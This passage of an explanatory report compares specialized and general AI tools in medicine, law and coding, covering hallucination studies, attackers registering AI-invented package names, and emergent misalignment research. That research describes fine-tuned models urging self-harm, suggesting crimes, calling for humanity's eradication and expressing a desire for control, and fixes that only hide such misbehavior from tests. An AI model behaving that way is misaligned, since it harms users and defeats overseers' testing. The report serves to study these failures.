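The physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented information, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because a system that gives a harmful answer to one question in 50 has about a 13% chance of giving none in a set of 100. The same reviewer complained that the revised paper still didn't sort the errors into types. The characterization claim depends on that information, which average ratings don't provide.

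Another reviewer questioned the word "generalist," since both assistants are language models that cover the whole of medicine. They are narrower than ChatGPT but much broader than a sepsis alert, and probably no one could list their possible errors in advance.

### When a refusal helps

A clinical assistant can also decline to answer. This is a failure in that the doctor gets no answer, but the doctor knows at once to look elsewhere.

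An assistant's refusals make its remaining answers more trustworthy only if it would have got most of the refused questions wrong, as with the questions System A flagged. Random refusals give the doctor fewer answers without making the rest more reliable.

One reviewer complained in the *Peer Review File* that the original version of the Nature Medicine study hadn't assessed whether the systems declined to answer when they should have. Average ratings can't show this. Even a correct refusal would probably lower an assistant's rating, because it isn't a complete answer.

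An assistant that relies on a fixed library presumably refuses more often when the library doesn't cover a topic. Experienced users would learn where the gaps are, so doctors might be able to predict some refusals before they ask. That would be an advantage of a narrow source of information. MedGemma's refusals in the robot test were just as visible, but nobody could have predicted them from the topic.

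### The opposite ranking

In a second large comparison, the clinical assistant ranked first. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The graders were 149 physicians, each working on questions from their own specialty. They compared two answers at a time, without seeing the systems' names, and chose the better one or called a tie on each of five qualities.

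The main result is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence had a win difference of 25 percentage points for accuracy and up to 39 for the other qualities. Claude and Gemini were close to zero for accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was at −21. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, graders judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and the rest were ties.

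An obvious reason for the reversal is that, in both studies, the better performer was the kind of system users had written the questions for. Physicians who use OpenEvidence have learned what to ask it, and its developers have tuned it for those users. Clinicians had originally typed the 100 hospital questions used by Vishwanath and colleagues into a version of GPT, so those questions have the opposite bias.

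But this can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where the general models had done better in the earlier study, and OpenEvidence still came out ahead, with a smaller lead of 14 points for accuracy. The systems had changed by then. The grading was also different, since language models marked the HealthBench answers in the Nature Medicine study, while physicians compared pairs of answers in the later study.

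OpenEvidence also helped run the second study, supplying the questions and emailing the surveys under a plan agreed with the researchers. Just over half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognized its style. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among graders without accounts but didn't disappear, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the result.

The graders' judgments of accuracy are a further problem. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. The median grader took about two minutes to judge a pair on all five qualities, which leaves little time to look anything up. Feng and colleagues measured which answers specialists prefer, and a specialist can prefer one of two wrong answers.

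Smaller studies also disagree. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that physicians who didn't know which system was which rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the European Union. One of the Nature Medicine reviewers cited the NOHARM safety test, on which a specialized model narrowly beat the best general one. In *Battle of the Bots*, which compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot ranked highest. A hospital therefore can't use one of these rankings to predict which system will do best on its own doctors' questions.

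The bone and joint study does identify one kind of error that doctors could anticipate. All or most of the tools got certain questions wrong, often because the evidence is thin or standard summaries give the recommendation little space. For example, one guideline lists smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, with unanimous expert support but little research behind it. Most of the tools instead chose more familiar risks, such as diabetes or kidney disease. A doctor who knows that a recommendation is obscure has a reason to check the answer, whether from a clinical assistant or a general chatbot.

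## Legal research tools compared with general chatbots

Lawyers should find it easier than doctors to check an AI system's answers, because a statement of law normally comes with a citation to the statute or court decision behind it. But lawyers don't always check. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Later that year, the two main American legal publishers released AI research tools that they said would avoid such errors. These tools are narrow by deployment. A general language model writes the answers using material retrieved from the publisher's own library. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI also use this method, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

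### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The technique adds a search engine to a language model.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the company splits its documents into passages. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a lawyer types a question, the software turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages closest to it. Some systems compare words instead and give rare words more weight.
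3. The software puts the closest passages into the language model's prompt along with the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them.
4. The model writes an answer, and the software links its citations to the documents.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

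Retrieval lets a language model consult documents when it answers a question. For example, the model can copy the year of an obscure court decision from the court's record instead of relying on its training, which may produce a plausible but wrong year.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected the vendors' promises in *Hallucination-Free?* before testing them. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool would answer from reliable sources or not at all. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations."

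The promise about links is that they will exclude made-up cases, and software can largely enforce it by comparing every citation with a list of real cases and deleting any that aren't on the list. No equally simple check can confirm that a real case supports the sentence that cites it.

Retrieval can also fetch the wrong law, because similar wording doesn't make a passage legally relevant. A decision that a higher court has overturned may match a question just as well as the decision that replaced it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

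### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues registered 202 legal questions before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. In spring 2024 they put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides by Thomson Reuters lawyers, while the other two search statutes and cases. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

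They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or didn't cite sources for its key statements.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
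| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers, and those were about as likely to be hallucinated as GPT-4's. As with clinical assistants, it matters which questions a tool refuses. Ask Practical Law AI's refusals seem to have depended mostly on what the guides happened to cover.

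Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so those two rows come close to comparing the same model with and without a legal database. With the database, there were 21 fewer hallucinated answers, 13 fewer accurate ones, and 34 more incomplete ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary," which may have led it to guess.

Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement counted against the whole answer. If errors were equally likely in every word, writing answers as long as Westlaw's would raise Lexis+ AI's error rate from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

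The researchers chose difficult questions on purpose, and these percentages are not estimates for a law firm's everyday work.

### Where the errors fell

Lawyers might expect trouble with questions that rest on a false premise, since chatbots tend to agree with their users. One such question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. Lawyers might also expect trouble with questions tied to a particular court or date, because the right answer varies between courts and over time.

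The next table gives the share of hallucinated answers for each type of question.

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80 questions) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Tied to a court or date (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Simple facts about a case (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

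Questions tied to a court or date were somewhat harder than general research for every system except Lexis+ AI. False premises caused less trouble than expected, and GPT-4 handled them better than Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, but by only two or three answers. 20 of Ask Practical Law AI's 22 answers were incomplete, which makes its 5% less impressive.

Retrieval prevented the most hallucinations on questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. But the legal tools often gave no usable answer to these questions. Westlaw's answers were incomplete for 23 of 30.

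In the general category, 20 questions asked for well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of them, which few lawyers would have predicted, while GPT-4 hallucinated on one and Lexis+ AI on none. On another 20 questions, about how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight and Westlaw's tool on five. Knowing one product's weak spots would have done little to help a lawyer predict the other's.

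False premises were a bigger problem in newer research systems. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems, pairing each of two search methods with each of four language models, on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code in French. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law.

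The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. On the GDPR, all six had their highest rate of unsupported answers on questions with false premises. For example, when a question wrongly assumes that companies must file their assessments in a public registry, a system may explain how to file them. On the civil code, four of the six did worst on questions about simple facts, although there were few such questions.

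The expert's new questions also changed which systems looked reliable. GPT-5 with word-based search had the lowest error rate on the original civil code questions, at 8%. On the expert's questions about the same code, its rate was 34%, as high as that of a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, with embedding search. Das and colleagues say the main trends held up, and Llama-based systems were generally the worst on both sets. But a law firm that had chosen GPT-5 with word-based search for its low error rate would have seen that rate roughly quadruple on the new questions, even though the law and the software were the same.

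### Real cases that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. None of the 20 legal-tool errors they describe in detail involves an invented case, though one involves an invented paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, so LexisNexis's promise about links may not always have held.

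An invented case is easy to catch. A lawyer or a clerk types the citation into a database, and nothing comes up. Errors about real cases take more work, and how much varies:

- Westlaw's tool answered that a decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed one by the US Supreme Court. Any American lawyer would know that this is impossible without looking anything up.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the very decision that had struck it down. Opening the link and finding the outcome would reveal the error.
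- Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. The relevant words do appear in the opinion, so a lawyer who skims for them could come away reassured.

Some of the Westlaw tool's statements came from overturned decisions but carried no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a filter meant to prevent bad citations removed the warning but left the bad law in the answer, making a silent failure even harder to notice.

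The two products' errors also had different causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning about the retrieved documents, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

Misattribution, or citing a real authority for something it doesn't support, is now common in court. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, of which 933 involved misattribution. The true share is probably higher, because judges and opposing lawyers are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist. The database isn't limited to legal research tools, so we can't tell from it how many of these errors came from such tools.

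Specialist tools do appear in court records. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

AI can help check citations, but it has trouble with subtler errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, searching in several steps, caught 84% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models also tend to accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page.

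*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem." The legal tools seem to have made that failure rare. A lawyer who uses them can expect most of the remaining errors to concern what real sources say, but has to read the sources to find those errors.

### Legal tools and ChatGPT in 2025

By 2025, ChatGPT could search the web instead of relying only on its training. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared it with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers who didn't use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later dropped because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citation quality for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

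The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. They did better on citations, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%, according to the legal technology site LawSites. The legal products' libraries apparently still helped them find authoritative sources but no longer helped them get the answer right.

Average scores were 14 points lower on the fourteen questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's average didn't change. On the one question that covered all 50 states, Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarized a secondary source, and ChatGPT answered correctly but cited weak sources. The weakness on multi-jurisdiction questions makes sense because a search that fetches the few closest passages is likely to miss some of the states. It's one of the better examples of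 a failure that lawyers can anticipate from the question alone.

The AI products also did badly when a question relied on unstated context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products either treated it as a real estate question or missed the right part of the law, and scored between 3% and 80%.

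The legal products didn't clearly differ from ChatGPT in how often they declined to answer. ChatGPT and Midpage each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often then answered from its own knowledge, which is the behavior Casetext had promised to prevent. These answers sometimes earned points, and grading that rewards them makes guessing look better than declining to answer.

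The scores don't show whether misattribution had become less common, because an answer could get the same low mark for citing a source that didn't support it as for omitting a needed citation. A lawyer would handle those two problems very differently.

The largest vendors are also missing. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before the results come out, which may make the published group look better than the market as a whole. The Stanford results are out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that they don't cover the vendors' newer products, Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé. Independent results for these are hard to find, so a firm that buys one has little basis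 for predicting its error rate.

### When the right case is missing

A safe tool should stop if its search fails to find the right case. Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions. In each excerpt, a court cites a case, and the model has to choose that case's holding (what it decided) from five options. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the excerpts and added the option "none of these."

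Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the excerpts where none was right. Most were cheap models run on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better.

Demir also tested four "decision models," which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. Like the digit reader, they can only choose from a fixed list, but this list includes "none." Jev, the most cautious, picked a holding for 30% of the excerpts that had no correct one. It also answered "none" for 26% of the excerpts that did have a correct holding, while the general models did so for less than 8%. Another decision model, pplx-decider, wrongly answered "none" only 2% of the time but picked a holding for 57% of the excerpts that had no correct one.

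Combining the two kinds of model worked better than relying on one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding for 18.4% of all excerpts. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of excerpts sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3% to 13%. That is a good trade if a wrong citation does much more harm than the loss of a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

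The clearest support for narrow training comes from a small general model, Qwen3-8B. Demir fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of this task with the correct answers:

| Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 44% | 75% |
| Picked a holding when none was right | 22% | 38% |
| Answered "none" when a holding was right | 58% | 7% |
| AUROC for detecting a missing holding | 0.66 | 0.89 |
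| Calibration score (1 is perfect) | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Before training, Qwen answered "none" most of the time, which is the only reason it rarely picked a wrong holding. After training, it was more accurate, and its probabilities predicted its errors much better. UltraMedical was still overconfident after its medical training. The difference may be that Demir trained Qwen on a closed question with known answers, the kind of task Relins and Birks have in mind when they argue for narrow tools.

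The test excerpts came from the same collection as the training examples, though, and a similar holding always took the place of the missing one. In practice, a case may also be useless because a later court overruled it or it comes from the wrong state. A lawyer can't assume the model's probabilities would be as reliable in those situations.

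## Code models: invented packages and the insecure-code experiment

Language models that write code sometimes call for software packages that don't exist. This is similar to citing an invented court case, except that anyone can create the missing package, and nobody can add the missing case to a court's records.

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers download them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Typing "pip install" and a name fetches a Python package. If a model has invented the name, the command normally fails with an error. But neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The command then works, and the programmer installs the attacker's code without any sign of trouble.

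### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Half of the requests were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original request, then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

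The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those packages didn't exist. The invented ones had 205,474 different names.

The next table averages the results for individual models by type.

| Models | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Code models with public weights (10 for Python, 8 for JavaScript) | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| General models with public weights (3) | 18.6% | 23.0% |
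| OpenAI's general models (3) | 4.5% | 6.0% |

Specialization made no visible difference in Python and may have hurt slightly in JavaScript. OpenAI's models did far better than both other groups, but they were probably also much larger than most of the models in those groups, so their breadth may not be the reason.

Meta's CodeLlama allows a closer comparison because Meta trained one version of it further on Python alone. In Python, the ordinary version invented 21.2% of the packages it named, and the Python version invented 21.0%. The totals are close because, with the extra training, the rate fell from 28.6% to 23.4% on Stack Overflow questions but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% on the other requests.

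Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, compared six code models with five general ones by the share of answers containing at least one invented package. The code models did worse in Python (30% against 15%), JavaScript (19% against 10%) and Rust, a less widely used language (32% against 17%). With so few models, the difference was statistically significant only for JavaScript, and that result disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o. They conclude that there is probably no meaningful difference between the two kinds.

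Three of their models are more informative than the averages, though, because they share an origin. Abacus.AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further to write code, and NVIDIA trained it further as a general assistant.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.9% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Dracarys (trained further for code) | 2.4% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Nemotron (trained further as a general assistant) | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

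Code training removed most of the errors in Python but few in the other two languages, while NVIDIA's general training removed most of them in all three. Each percentage comes from 455 answers about only 13 tasks, several of them obscure, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary work. Still, a company that tested Dracarys only in Python would have badly underestimated its errors in JavaScript.

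### What had changed by 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five general models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named. The best of them was no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study, but models with public weights had caught up. One of these, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8% of the packages it named, compared with an average of about 22% for such models in 2024. Churilov didn't test any code-specialized models.

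The error rate of a leading general model has therefore become fairly easy to forecast, but the split of errors between programming languages has been less stable. The 2024 models invented more packages in JavaScript than in Python, on average, while all five of the newer models invented more in Python. A team that used the older results to decide which code to check most carefully would have picked the wrong language.

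These rates also depend heavily on how researchers count, so a rate from one study is a poor basis for judging a model in another. Churilov's first published rates were about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct code as invented packages. A Python program can refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry, such as "yaml" for PyYAML. Modules that come with Python can also be miscounted. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting them as inventions would have raised the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

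### Errors that come back

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models repeat the same invented package name. They took 500 requests that had led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times, using four models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

This split makes the persistent names easy to find. If the other 18% of names recur half the time, repeating every request once would bring back 52% of the names, and about 83% of those would be names that recur every time.

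Few of the systems in earlier sections make errors that anyone can predict this precisely. The maker of a coding assistant can run it on thousands of common requests, list the invented package names and block them. The models can also help check names. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages named in their own answers were real, three were more than 75% accurate. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to accept every name as real.

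An attacker can build the same list, so predictability helps whoever acts on it first. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160, and registering a package is free. A false name that appears once is nearly useless to an attacker, but one that appears every time someone asks a common question could keep bringing in victims.

Defenders also need a separate list for each model. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were ones that only one model produced. Even Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only 18% of all the names that either invented. An attacker can pick just the names that several models invent, and Churilov found 104 that all five models invented. Outsiders can't register all of these, because some belong to reserved groups of names or break a registry's rules.

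Checking that a package exists before installing it stops working as a defense once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues warn in *Package Hallucinations* (2025). *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small coding models that run on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

Krishna and colleagues propose a better check, which uses the registry as it stood when the model's training data ended. The model can't have learned about a package that appeared later, so a match with a newer package is suspicious. The check also flags legitimate new packages, which someone has to review by hand.

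Attackers don't seem to be using invented names much so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone had registered 25 about six months later, and at least one of those had carried malware. Churilov had accidentally left a list of names online for most of that time, but the names on it were not registered more often than the rest. Old attacks may be a bigger concern, because the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

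Developers can also reduce this error through training, but the model may then write worse code. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two code models on the models' own earlier answers, after removing those with invented packages. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, lower than that of any OpenAI model in the study. But the share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51% to 25%. Users would have had fewer invented packages, which can be caught with a list of names, but more faulty programs, which are much harder to detect.

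### Rust and newer packages

Training data contains less code in little-used languages, so specialized training should help most with those languages. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested this with 2,794 tasks in Rust, whose packages are called crates. On average, three general models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus) invented 23.3% of the crates they named, and three code models invented 20.8%.

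The code models had a slightly lower average error rate, but Gemini, a general model, had the lowest single rate, 16.2%. The code models' rates were closer together, between 19% and 22%, while the general models' ranged from 16% to 27%. Size made almost no difference among the six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which all stayed between 19% and 22% although the largest was 64 times the size of the smallest. Someone who had tested one of these code models could have forecast the others' error rates quite well, which modestly favors specialization.

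The errors also followed patterns. Nearly half of the invented names were parts of Rust's standard library that the models had apparently treated as separate crates. Of the other names, 86% were within five character changes of an existing crate. In Python, Spracklen and colleagues found that almost half of the invented names were at least six changes away from any real package. A tool that suggests the nearest real name would therefore work better in Rust than in Python.

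Some of the Rust errors may be counting mistakes. A Rust program that has imported the standard library's "thread" module can correctly write "thread::spawn," which looks like a reference to a crate called "thread." The most common false names also include "thashset" and "ttcplistener," which look like the standard types HashSet and TcpListener with a stray t in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. If such names were miscounted, the true rates are lower for both kinds of model. A false crate name is less dangerous than a false install command, because Rust downloads a crate only if the programmer lists it in a separate file.

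Any model, however specialized, should have trouble with software that appears after its training. Spracklen and colleagues compared requests about topics and packages that were popular in 2023 with requests about older ones. All 16 models invented packages more often for the recent topics, by about 10% on average.

The researchers attribute at least part of this to the models' training cutoff. But Churilov's models had the same weakness on the same requests, although their training data almost certainly covered 2023. On Stack Overflow questions, they invented 3.1% of packages for the 2023 topics and 2.3% for the others. The packages that became popular in 2023 may have less written about them, in which case a later training cutoff won't fully solve the problem.

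Packages that registries had deleted accounted for only 133 of the more than 76,000 false Python names. A registry check would not catch a model calling a function that a real package has since renamed. That error usually appears when someone runs the part of the program that contains it.

### Training on insecure code

Invented packages are at least programming mistakes, so a company that buys a coding model would expect to test for them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a failure that the company would have had no reason to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on programming examples, which were 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw.

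The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers and users want.

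*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports such answers about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These figures come from questions chosen to elicit the behavior, so they don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to produce it. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect when the only change to the examples was that users asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

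Betley's team found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

### Bad advice has the same effect

Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then replaced the code with bad advice in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. They used 6,000 questions for each field. Bad advice in every field produced more misalignment than the insecure code did, and good advice on the same questions produced none. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions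 included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than ridiculous ones, and people checking training data by eye are likely to miss them. Removing GPT-4o's safety training beforehand made no meaningful difference. OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

Other teams have found the effect in open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. UltraMedical's overconfidence after medical training was a milder change, and it stayed within medicine.

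### Why the damage spreads

The best-developed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on, including villains and con artists. Training on insecure code makes the malicious characters more prominent, because a malicious programmer is more likely than a careful one to write flawed code without warning the user. These malicious characters also give bad answers about money and health.

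A simplified calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the model mixes several characters, and character k has a weight w. After a training example, each weight changes according to how likely that character was to give the answer in the example:

new wₖ = wₖ · p(answer | k) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(answer | j)

Suppose a careful assistant starts with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. If the careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, one insecure example raises the malicious character's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if a student has asked for insecure code for a class, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the weights stay about the same, which fits the classroom control result.

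Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most after the harmful training and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model's answers became misaligned.

Ten features had the strongest effect. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona," responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

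Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they strengthened one feature at a time, previously well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that might have produced these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

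A second explanation concerns the training process. A model could fit the insecure examples by learning to write flawed code but otherwise behave normally, or by learning to be harmful in general. The examples contain only code, so they are consistent with both. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that models learn the general version because the training process finds it more easily. This is compatible with the first explanation, since strengthening an existing villain may be easier than building a new, narrow habit.

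The cause is still unsettled. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet say which explanation predicts the results best.

### Limits of the effect

Even the misaligned GPT-4o answered most questions acceptably. Wang and colleagues also reversed almost all of the misalignment in one model by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Training evidently doesn't add up evidence as neatly as the calculation with two characters assumes, because by that calculation 120 good examples should not outweigh 6,000 bad ones.

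A few bad examples in a large dataset may not be enough to cause visible harm. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once three-quarters of the examples were bad. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own programs and only a few have security flaws, the share of bad examples is probably well below that level.

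*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more brittle than earlier work suggests. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. Measured rates of misalignment also vary with the questions chosen and the model that grades the answers.

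These objections concern the size and stability of the effect more than its existence. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For comparison, they also trained models on harmless answers to the same questions, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned behavior can misbehave in quite different ways, so the rate alone doesn't predict which kind to expect. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

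A fix that appears to work can also hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in ordinary data, or training on harmless data afterward, made models pass general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data, as a coding assistant's everyday prompts do.

Researchers can now predict some of this. In OpenAI's study, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of the model's answers still found nothing wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. Both methods came after the discovery of emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge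 that they were looking for misbehavior they already knew about.

### Narrow data in a general model

The experiment is direct evidence against applying the exclusion claim to models made narrow by further training. Betley and colleagues' training data covered one programming language and one kind of task, which is about as narrow as a developer could make it. But GPT-4o could still discuss money, health and politics, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights without removing what it learned earlier. The same weights produce its code and its advice, so training that targets one can alter the other.

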